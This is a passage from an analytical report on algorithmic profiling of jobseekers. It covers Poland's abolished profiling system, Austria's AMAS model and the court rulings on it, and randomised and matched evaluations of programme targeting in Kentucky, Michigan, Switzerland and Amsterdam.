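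Staff asked each unemployed person a set of questions, and a computer turned the answers into a profile. The 24 questions measured a person's "distance from the labour market" and their "readiness to enter or return" to it, according to Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people*. The inputs included disability and place of residence, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon.

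People in the first profile were assumed to need little more than a job offer, and those in the second could get most kinds of help. The third profile was for people the system classed as lacking "employment potential". *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of the unemployed were placed there and lost access to most programmes. They were left mainly with special programmes and joint schemes with social-assistance offices, and they could not appeal against the classification. The government did not consult unions and civil-society groups on the scoring rules or publish them, so people couldn't tell which answer had put them in the third profile.

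The rules also departed from the legislation they were supposed to apply. In a case study of the algorithm, Mazur found discrepancies that went well beyond the adjustments needed to turn a law into software and amounted to political decisions.

Staff could change the computer's result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to ministry figures from the system's early period. By comparison, Swedish caseworkers departed from 13.5 per cent of recommendations. The low Polish figure may mean that staff agreed with the computer or had no time to challenge it. It may also understate their role, because they recorded the answers and could have influenced the result before the computer calculated it.

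Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal. In June 2018 the Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify what data job centres could collect for profiling. The Supreme Audit Office had also criticised the system, and parliament abolished profiling in 2019. The Tribunal did not address whether people in the third profile would have benefited from the programmes they lost. Austrian researchers have since studied that question using Austrian data.

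### How the Austrian model worked

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), commissioned a research company, Synthesis Forschung, to build a model called AMAS ("labour market chances assistance system"). Austrians know it as the AMS algorithm. AMS piloted it briefly in autumn 2018 but never used it as a live system, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023).

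Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, describe how it worked. The model sorted clients by thirteen characteristics:

- sex, age, nationality, education, health impairment and childcare duties
- occupation, days in work, number of unemployment spells, length of those spells, and past participation in programmes
- how long the current spell had lasted, and the type of regional labour market

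It then calculated what share of past clients with the same combination had found work, and used that share as the new client's predicted chance. If 300 past clients match a 52-year-old woman on every characteristic, and 60 of them had at least six months of unsubsidised work in the next two years, her predicted chance of the same result is 20 per cent.

This method is easier to explain to a client than a random forest, but it needs data on many past clients. The categories that AMS published allow roughly 90,000 combinations, even without counting the length of the current spell, while Austria had about 350,000 registered jobseekers at its 2017 peak. Many combinations would therefore contain hardly anyone. When a group was too small, the model dropped characteristics one by one until the group was large enough. AMS also calculated the chances separately for young people, recent immigrants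 and others with incomplete records.

The model made two predictions for each client, and each prediction had its own cut-off.

| Group | How a person got there | What AMS planned to offer |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least a 66% chance of three months' unsubsidised work within the next seven months | Little support and no costly programmes |
| Middle | Everyone else | The most intensive counselling and access to all programmes |
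| Low | Less than a 25% chance of six months' unsubsidised work within the next 24 months | Mainly an outside counselling service |

The woman in the example would be in the low group. If 80 of the 300 past clients had found work instead of 60, she would have been in the middle group, with access to a wage subsidy or a long course. Chance alone could produce much of that difference. If the true chance of finding work is 25 per cent, the share of 300 clients who find it will usually be between 20 and 30 per cent.

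Some rules overrode the predictions. Anyone with a job offer went into the high group. Because Austria guarantees training to many young people, nobody under 25 could be in the low group.

AMS called the score a "second opinion" and left the final decision to its advisers. In training slides from April 2020, however, AMS told staff that advisers decided unless one of these fixed rules applied or a separate "perspective check" produced a different result from theirs (AMS, 2020).

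### Why AMS wanted to concentrate on the middle

The number of jobseekers registered with AMS rose by about 100,000 between 2011 and 2017, while its budget stagnated. AMS managers also believed that their programmes were becoming less effective.

They expected most people in the high group to find work without help, so costly programmes for them would be largely deadweight. They thought people in the low group were too far from the labour market to gain much from a course or a subsidised job. A place would then make the most difference to someone in the middle group. This is true in the invented example at the start, where help adds 10 points to the chances of medium-risk group B but only 7 to those of high-risk group C. If the real programmes had worked like that, the Austrian plan would have produced more jobs than ranking people by risk.

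AMS still planned to offer the low group a voluntary service, run by outside organisations, with individual and group counselling, workshops, help with health problems and a place to drop in. Someone with heavy debts and a drinking problem may well need that before a welding course. AMS told clients that outside counsellors would free its own staff to spend more time on people with medium chances, and that it would keep finding vacancies for everyone. People in target groups named by federal programme rules would also have kept their access to those programmes.

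Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, place more weight on the budget. They studied eight official documents and replies to public inquiries, and found that AMS first wanted to serve more people with the same money, but by 2019 the labour ministry was presenting the model as a way to save on staff and resources. If the aim was to save, money taken from the low group would not necessarily have gone to the middle group.

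### What the programmes did for each group

AMS already had years of records on who had joined which programme, so it could have tested its central assumption before building the plan around it. Eppel and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research did test it. Vienna's Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, which represent employees, commissioned an earlier German-language version of the study, *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022).

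AMS's own scores were not available for research, so Eppel and colleagues rebuilt the model with logistic regression and applied it to people unemployed between 2014 and 2017. They used cut-offs of 55 and 30 per cent instead of 66 and 25, and lowered the upper one to match the size and make-up of AMS's groups more closely. This put 13 per cent of the unemployed in the high group, 59 per cent in the middle group and 28 per cent in the low group. Almost two-thirds of the low group had already been unemployed long-term. The groups are therefore approximations, but the period is suitable because AMS had not yet used any scores to decide who got a place.

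They estimated programme effects with propensity score matching, as New Zealand's ministry did for youth coaching. They matched each person who started a programme in a given month with up to four similar people who were eligible but did not start one that month, then compared how many in each group were later in unsubsidised work. They matched only people who had been unemployed for about the same length of time, using 15 years of work history and data on health, education, earlier programmes and local labour-market conditions.

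The table gives the results three years after people started. The last column shows how the number of people in work would change if AMS moved 100 places from the low group to the middle group and the average effects stayed the same.

| Programme | Middle group: without → with | Effect (points) | Low group: without → with | Effect (points) | Moving 100 places to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
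| Training commissioned by AMS | 46.0% → 50.5% | +4.5 | 21.5% → 23.8% | +2.3 | 2.2 more in work |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 48.3% → 53.9% | +5.7 | 21.1% → 27.6% | +6.5 | 0.8 fewer |
| Temporary jobs in public or non-profit bodies | 38.7% → 43.1% | +4.4 | 18.4% → 24.0% | +5.6 | 1.2 fewer |
| Wage subsidies, compared with all similar unemployed people | 47.8% → 66.1% | +18.3 | 25.1% → 49.0% | +23.9 | 5.6 fewer |
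| Wage subsidies, compared with people who found an unsubsidised job | 65.2% → 66.1% | +1.0 | 49.0% → 49.0% | 0.0 | 1.0 more |

Wage subsidies appear twice because nobody knows how many of the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway. The comparison with all similar unemployed people overstates the effect because it counts every subsidised job as a gain. The other comparison understates it by assuming that every participant would have found a job that month without the subsidy. An earlier Austrian evaluation estimated that about half of such jobs would have existed anyway. That puts the effect halfway between the two comparisons, at about 12 points in the low group and 10 in the middle group. By the same method, the low group gains more unless over 85 per cent of the jobs would have existed without the subsidy. Employers are also more likely to hire someone from the middle group without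 a subsidy, which strengthens the case for subsidising the low group.

Eppel and colleagues conclude that the low group clearly gained more than the middle group from temporary public and non-profit jobs, but the gap of 1.2 points is smaller than its margin of error of about 1.4 points. It is safer to conclude that the low group gained at least about as much as the middle group, both from these jobs and from course subsidies. This still undermines AMS's plan, which depended on the low group gaining less.

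Training is the exception. It raised employment by about twice as many percentage points in the middle group as in the low group, a difference far too large to be chance. Eppel and colleagues point out that the effect relative to each group's starting level was slightly larger in the low group (10.8 per cent against 9.9), but an agency that wants more people in work should compare how many more people get jobs. AMS was therefore right about training, which was bigger than the three other programmes combined, although nearly three-quarters of the participants already came from the middle group, which limits how many places it could have moved there.

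As in New Zealand, hidden differences could distort the results. If caseworkers offered subsidised jobs only to the most motivated people in the low group, the estimates for that group would be too high, and extending the subsidy to others would help less than they suggest. Eppel and colleagues left out people with asylum or subsidiary protection because their records were too uncertain, so the findings may not apply to them. The table shows effects per participant, not per euro, so a cheap course could be a better use of money than an expensive subsidy with twice the effect.

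Effects also varied widely between subgroups within the low and middle groups. Eppel and colleagues therefore consider three groups too coarse for deciding who gets a place, and suggest that predicting programme effects directly may work better than predicting employment. Their evidence would support AMS shifting some training towards the middle group, but not withdrawing wage subsidies from the low group.

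### Sex, care duties and nationality

Public debate in Austria was more about the characteristics in the model than about programme effects. An example that AMS published to explain the model gave women a coefficient of −0.14 and counted care duties only for women. It also gave people from outside the EU a lower score than Austrians.

The coefficient for women is fairly small. A man exactly at the 66 per cent cut-off would have been placed in the high group, while a woman with otherwise identical records would have scored about 63 per cent and been placed in the middle group, where she would have received more help. The published example covers only the short-term prediction, which decides who enters the high group. A similar coefficient in the long-term prediction would harm women, because it would move some of them from the middle group to the low group.

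AMS replied that the model describes the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers are less willing to hire mothers, a model that ignored this would overestimate mothers' chances. AMS's president said the model counted care duties only for women because they had hardly any effect on men's employment. AMS also told Austria's equal-treatment ombud that it already used these characteristics to define target groups for its programmes, and that work history had the strongest influence on the score. Austria's Ombudsman Board also heard the argument, in the model's favour, that caseworkers had judged clients' chances more pessimistically than the software did. The German caseworkers whom van den Berg and colleagues studied were also too pessimistic.

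This is a reasonable defence of the prediction but not of the plan. In Flanders, a model that predicts lower chances of finding work for foreign-born jobseekers because employers discriminate against them can lead to more offers of help. Under the Austrian plan, the same accurate prediction could have put them in the low group and denied them a wage subsidy, adding to the disadvantage they already faced from employers.

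Allhutter and colleagues add that the plan could have made the model's predictions come true. AMS intended to update the model with new data. If people in the low group lost access to programmes that worked for them, fewer would find work, and the next version of the model would predict even lower chances for similar people. The estimates for wage subsidies suggest that this could have happened. AMS had initially cited a policy of equal funding for men and women as a safeguard, but that policy had since ended.

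They also criticise how coarse the categories were. The model recorded health as impaired or not impaired, and occupation as production or services, so it put a software developer and a cleaner in the same occupational category. AMS denied using ethnic origin, but it had a separate version of the model for people with a "migration background" and incomplete records. AMS said that a large share of refugees fell into the low group. That alone doesn't prove that the predictions for refugees were wrong, and AMS did not publish enough about accuracy by group for outsiders to check.

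In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) ran the first test of the model's fairness on real jobseekers. They rebuilt the version for young adults from published coefficients and used data on 678 people under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, testing the model on about 200 of them. It classified 67 per cent correctly, but only about a third of these young people found work within the period, so a model that predicted that nobody would find work would have done about as well. Half of those the model put in the high group did not find work.

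The model was too optimistic about young women's chances of finding work. Women in the sample found work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the model predicted a gap of 19 points. Among people who did not find work, it also put women in the high group more often than men, again by 19 points. These women would have received little support as a result.

The finding depends on very few people. The published rates imply that the high group contained roughly 17 women and 2 men, and that fewer than a dozen people were placed there by mistake. The finding also concerns only the high cut-off, since AMS's rules kept people under 25 out of the low group. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates reduced the 19-point gap in wrong placements to 4 points. However, overall accuracy fell to 64 per cent, and only 38 per cent of those then placed in the high group found work. The study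 did not test nationality.

### Automated decisions under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. National law may allow such decisions if it protects people's rights. The dispute over AMAS was about whether advisers would use its scores only as information or would in practice follow them.

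Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before its planned nationwide launch. It found that AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis and that the system involved prohibited profiling. AMS's governing statute does let it process data such as sex and nationality where this is essential to its legal tasks (JUSLINE, *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung*). In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS, and the authority appealed.

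In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a related case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. Having an employee sign off every result may therefore not stop the process from counting as automated. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court then overturned the 2020 judgment and told the lower court to examine whether the scores would largely determine advisers' decisions. If they did, AMS would need a specific law.

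The lower court ruled for AMS again on 1 September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court reasoned that the system was not prohibited automated decision-making because advisers kept full power to decide and could use additional information to override the score. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

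The court had to judge a system that had only run in a short pilot. Polish staff were also allowed to change a profile but almost never did. If AMS had introduced the model, the share of scores that advisers overrode would have been better evidence of whether advisers were really making the decisions, especially for people just below the low cut-off.

AMS's court victory came too late to save AMAS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had already deleted everything, including almost all of the roughly €2.5 million worth of development work, because the 2020 ban also covered storing the data. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, said the agency would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

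A successor to AMAS might fall under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential assistance benefits and services. A score that decides who may get a wage subsidy could plausibly count, though the Act does not mention job programmes. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not if they profile individuals. It is less clear whether a model as simple as AMAS is an AI system at all, because it mostly looked up averages for similar people.

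The Act requires risk management, suitable data, record-keeping and effective human oversight for high-risk systems. As adopted, it set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

The Commission also proposed changes to data-protection law, including one that would let organisations treat developing or operating an AI system as a "legitimate interest" that can justify using personal data. This would probably do little for an employment service, because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks. In its newsletter, Austria's data protection authority expected negotiations to take at least two to three years (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Neither the data-protection rules nor the AI Act requires an agency to show that a programme helps the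 people it favours more than the people it turns away.

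## Trials in Kentucky, Switzerland and Amsterdam: does targeting improve outcomes?

The Austrian estimates came from matching, but there is also evidence from random assignment. In the 1990s, Kentucky's employment offices chose at random among unemployed people with the same risk score.

### Drawing lots among equal scores in Kentucky

Under a US programme set up in 1993, people who are likely to stay on unemployment insurance for a long time must attend re-employment services or risk losing their benefits. Kentucky's model predicts how much of their 26 weeks of benefits claimants will use and converts the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. It leaves out sex, age, race, ethnicity and veteran status because federal rules prohibit their use.

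Each office filled its weekly places from the highest score down. If ten people shared a score of 16 and only seven places remained, a random draw decided which seven had to attend. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, compared 1,236 people assigned to the programme by these draws with 745 who were exempted. The economy was strong, so offices had room for 83 per cent of all claimants, and some draws involved scores as low as 6.

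People who had to attend claimed benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks and received $143 less. They earned $1,054 more in the year after they claimed. Black and colleagues think the 2.2 weeks may be somewhat too high, because $143 is less than the average weekly benefit of $168. When people claimed again in the same year, the records sometimes updated the money but not the weeks. The system cost about $12 per person, or $22 including start-up costs, not counting longer courses from outside providers.

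A non-randomised evaluation of the same programme had found no effect on earnings. Matched comparisons that use richer records, like those in New Zealand and Austria, may be more reliable, but the Kentucky example is a reason to treat them with caution.

### Leaving before the services began

Most of the effect came before anyone could have learned much from the services. A letter telling people they had to attend usually arrived in the third or fourth week. About 13 per cent of those selected stopped claiming after the first two weeks, against 4 per cent of those exempted. That early gap was about three-quarters of the largest the two groups reached. The services took most participants only four to six hours.

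Most of the earnings gain also came early, with $525 in the first three months and $344 in the next three. After that, the two groups earned about the same until the data ended at 18 months. Black and colleagues conclude that the obligation mainly prompted people who were ready for work to take a job sooner. People in the programme were also 6 percentage points more likely to stop claiming benefits and then return to them, which may mean that some of those jobs were a poor fit.

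These people were financially better off on average, since their extra earnings were much larger than the benefits they lost. But the score was meant to identify people who would struggle to find work, and much of the gain came from people who could find it fairly easily. For them, being flagged acted as a deadline. Everyone in this trial had worked recently enough to qualify for unemployment insurance, so a deadline might do nothing for someone who has been on welfare for ten years and has no job to go to.

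### Effects at different scores

If the people at highest risk benefit most, the effects should grow as the score rises. These are the estimates for four ranges of scores.

| Score | Weeks on benefits | Benefits received | Earnings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–13 | −2.2 | −$270 | +$940 |
| 14–15 | −1.9 | −$14 | −$1,257 |
| 16 | −3.1 | −$466 | +$4,176 |
| 17–19 | −1.9 | +$182 | +$690 |

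The figures do not rise steadily in any column. Earnings are the only outcome on which the four groups differ by more than chance would explain, and the gain there is concentrated at a score of 16. Black and colleagues therefore question using expected time on benefits to decide who must attend.

The evidence against gains rising with score is weaker than it looks in the table. Given the margins of error, the programme could have cut the highest scorers' time on benefits by anywhere from 2.3 weeks more to 3.1 weeks less than the lowest scorers'. The table also partly compares offices, because the score at which places ran out varied mostly between offices. The trial does not support the idea that high scorers gain most, but it is too small to rule it out.

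The Kentucky programme affected people very differently. In their 2002 working paper, Black and colleagues reject the assumption that everyone gained by the same amount. An agency could therefore do better than a lottery if it knew who would gain, but Kentucky's score did not predict this.

### Matching welfare recipients to providers in Michigan

From 1998 to 2000, an early pilot in Kalamazoo, Michigan, used a model to decide where welfare recipients went for help. Everyone in the state's Work First programme there had to go to one of three providers, and staff had previously assigned them at random. The model predicted a person's chance of keeping a job for 90 days in a row from facts such as schooling, past work and earlier failures to comply with the programme. *Design, Implementation, and Evaluation of the Work First Profiling Pilot Project* (Eberts, 2002) describes how it worked for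 single parents.

At each orientation session, a laptop ranked the people present. For half of them, the agency sent the lowest-ranked 40 per cent to one provider, the next 20 per cent to a second and the highest 40 per cent to a third. It chose these matches using past data and staff opinion about whom each provider served best. It assigned the other half to the three providers at random.

Eberts reports that the best matching of groups to providers raised the share of people who kept a job by 25 per cent compared with random assignment. This figure comes from applying the success rate of each small group in the half of participants assigned at random to everyone with similar scores, not from the results of people the agency actually matched. One of those groups consisted of only 26 people with middling scores who were randomly assigned to the second provider, and 37 per cent of them kept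 a job. In the other half, the agency deliberately sent 194 people with middling scores to the same provider, and 17 per cent of them kept a job.

According to the published rates, about 18.9 per cent of the matched half kept a job for 90 days, against 17.6 per cent of the half assigned at random. This relative gain of 7 per cent could easily be due to chance. Eberts's estimate that the system returned between 3.25 and 5.8 times its cost is based on 47 extra people in lasting work, but the direct comparison suggests about 13.

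The model's predictions also became less accurate over time. In its training data, people who enrolled later did worse, and the model extended that trend forward each month. The average predicted chance of keeping a job fell from about 30 per cent to 5 per cent, far below the share who actually kept one. The ranking stayed fairly accurate, which was all the agency needed, but a fixed cut-off would have put almost everybody in the lowest group.

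### Predicting the effect of each programme

The Michigan agency assumed that people at similar risk need the same provider. A more ambitious model estimates how each individual would do in each programme. Let Y⁰ be a person's later employment without a programme, Y¹ with the first programme, Y² with the second and so on, and let X be what the agency knows about the person. A risk model estimates only E[Y⁰ | X], the expected outcome without a programme. The other kind estimates E[Yʳ | X] for every option r, and recommends the option with the highest value. The predicted effect of programme r is

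E[Yʳ | X] − E[Y⁰ | X]

*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a Swiss tool that predicted how many of the next 12 months a jobseeker would spend in stable employment, meaning a job lasting at least three months. One jobseeker's predictions looked like this:

| Option | Months in stable employment |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer course | 6.1 |
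| Further training | 5.7 |
| Language course | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job-search and personality course | 2.7 |

A risk model would have produced only the 6.7. The tool also indicated which differences were too small to trust. Here it marked the first two options as the best and left the choice between them to the caseworker. It updated its predictions every two weeks because the best time to start a course can depend on how long someone has been unemployed.

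Such a model needs far more data than a risk model. The Swiss researchers used records on 460,442 people who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003, with monthly work and earnings histories going back to 1990. They needed enough past participants of each kind in each programme, so they combined 43 types into a handful of broad categories. The tool could recommend a language course, for example, but not choose between intermediate and advanced English.

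The invented groups from the start show why the samples have to be so large. Without help, people in group B have a 50 per cent chance of work and people in group C 15 per cent, and an agency could detect that gap with records on about a dozen people from each group. The programme's effects on the two groups are 10 points and 7 points. To detect the difference between those effects with similar confidence, the agency would need about 3,500 people with the programme and 3,500 without it in each group, or 14,000 in total, even if it assigned everyone at random.

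Most agencies have no data from random assignment, so they have to assume that their records contain everything that influenced both the caseworker's choice of programme and the person's chances of work. They can check a risk score against a hold-out sample, but not an individual's predicted effect, because the records show how each person fared either with a programme or without it, never both. The programmes may also have changed since the agency collected the data.

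### What Swiss caseworkers did with the recommendations

The case for the Swiss tool rested partly on a simulation. In *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?*, Lechner and Smith examined how caseworkers assigned unemployed people to programmes in 1998. The published version reports that the caseworkers' choices led to about the same employment rate as random assignment would have, and that statistical rules would have done substantially better, even with a limited number of places.

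No agency had used those rules, so the gain is an estimate from past records. It depends on the same assumption that the records capture everything important. Lechner and Smith also mention that federal rules required a minimum number of participants, which may have pushed caseworkers to fill places rather than choose carefully.

Caseworkers may also have had other aims. In a survey that Behncke and colleagues cite, about 40 per cent of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve their personal situation. Only 25 per cent named a quick return to work, which the law emphasises. A caseworker who sends an isolated client to a course mainly to meet people will seem bad at judging which programmes help people find work.

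In 2005 the Swiss government tested the tool in 21 employment offices. Behncke and colleagues randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers access to its predictions. All of them could still choose any programme. The researchers also computed predictions for the other caseworkers' clients, but showed them to no one, to measure how often caseworkers' choices would have matched the tool by coincidence.

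Access to the tool did not change how often caseworkers' decisions matched its recommendations. Within 90 days, their decisions matched its top recommendation for 12 per cent of clients, with or without access. Doing nothing counted as a match when the tool recommended no programme. Counting a match with any option in the tool's set of best choices raises the figure to 29 per cent in both groups.

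Caseworkers opened the predictions for only 37 per cent of their clients, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. But Behncke and colleagues found no clear sign that opening a prediction changed the choice of programme. They suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more or feared that the government would later make the tool binding. Similar fears, along with worries about data security, had helped to end the Canadian system before it was used.

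The trial therefore could not show whether the recommendations were any good. To find out, the government would have had to get caseworkers to follow them for a random group of clients. Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers to comply during a pilot. This would produce an answer, but it might be unpopular, since a caseworker who rejected a recommendation for good reasons would lose money.

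### Who gets which programme in Amsterdam

Swiss caseworkers might have ignored the predictions because they came from a computer. In Amsterdam, caseworkers took part in the experiment and then heard the results in person.

*Caseworker's discretion and the effectiveness of welfare-to-work programs* (Bolhaar, Ketel and van der Klaauw, 2020) covers people over 27 who went on welfare between April 2012 and March 2013. A profiling program had put all of them in the class expected to find work within six months. That class contained about 40 per cent of applicants, so the study provides little evidence about the people at highest risk. New recipients were assigned to the caseworker in their office with the fewest clients, which in practice was like random assignment.

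Every three months, the researchers gave each caseworker one of five instructions for new clients:

- offer counselling, with regular meetings about job search
- send clients to an eight-week job-search course
- match clients directly to vacancies, if necessary with a wage subsidy or an unpaid trial period
- offer no programme
- choose freely, as usual

Caseworkers could depart from an instruction if it did not suit a client, and they often did. Only 36 per cent of people whose caseworkers were instructed to offer the course took it. The results below therefore show the effect of that instruction on everyone it covered, whether or not they took the course, compared with the instruction to offer nothing.

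| Instruction | Weeks on welfare in the first year | Weeks worked | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | −1.0 | +0.2 | −€633 |
| Job-search course | −0.2 | −2.1 | −€1,793 |
| Direct matching | −2.3 | +2.4 | +€262 |
| Free choice | −1.8 | +1.7 | −€240 |

Of these figures, only the loss of earnings from the course is clearly different from zero. Bolhaar and colleagues think the course steered people towards temporary agency work with too few hours. The welfare agency had designed it for more disadvantaged people and opened it to this group to fill the places. Measured week by week, direct matching and free choice significantly increased the number of people leaving welfare, but neither raised total income, because most of the jobs paid no more than the benefit.

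Letting caseworkers choose freely did no better than direct matching for everyone, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage. If caseworkers had been good at choosing the right programme for each client, free choice should have beaten every fixed instruction.

When free to choose, the caseworkers also differed widely in which programmes they used. Some almost never used direct matching, while others used it for most of their clients. Many never sent anyone to the course, but a few did so very often. Bolhaar and colleagues found no sign that caseworkers got better results with their favourite programme, which could have justified specialising. Clients had been assigned to caseworkers more or less at random, so much of the difference in treatment depended on which caseworker a person happened to get.

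Offices also differed in ways that bear on cream-skimming. In the Centre/East office, letting caseworkers choose freely, rather than instructing them to offer nothing, raised the chance of counselling by 67 percentage points for the least vulnerable people but by only about 5 points for the most vulnerable. In two other offices, the more vulnerable people got more counselling. All of these caseworkers were employed by the same city under the same rules, so neither pattern is inevitable in a public agency.

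The researchers presented the results at every office and then asked caseworkers whether they had changed their minds. Of the 36 whose answers they report, 43 per cent now thought direct matching less useful, and about as many thought it more useful. The course had reduced earnings, but some 29 per cent now thought more highly of it and 31 per cent planned to use it more. More than half planned to use more counselling, although the trial had found no clear benefit from it.

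These are stated plans from a small group, and nobody recorded what the caseworkers did next. Some of the answers may also reflect other values. Several caseworkers, for example, disliked direct matching because it gave employers free labour without much commitment in return. The researchers conclude that knowing which programmes work is not enough, and that an agency may have to close a harmful programme or restrict who can join it. Closing the course would not have required a model, and it might have helped this group more than better predictions about whom to send.

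### People whom no programme helps much

A rule based on programme effects could still leave out the people in greatest need. If the Swiss tool predicted that someone would work half a month under every option, the estimated gain from any programme would be zero, and an agency short of places would put that person last. The Swedish study's weighting is one way to correct for this. The problem does not always arise, since Austria's low group gained about as much from some programmes as people with better prospects.

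The choice of outcome can make the problem worse. Suppose Kentucky had trained a model to predict how much its programme would reduce benefit payments. The model would probably have ranked people who could leave benefits as soon as they got a letter above those who needed several months of training. The agency would have saved money by concentrating on its easiest cases, much as a cream-skimming contractor does, although the programme would have caused the savings.

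An agency can avoid part of this conflict by using predicted risk to decide who gets a place and predicted effects to decide which programme they enter. People at high risk would then keep their priority, and someone like the jobseeker in the Swiss example would not be put on a job-search course expected to reduce his time in work by four months.
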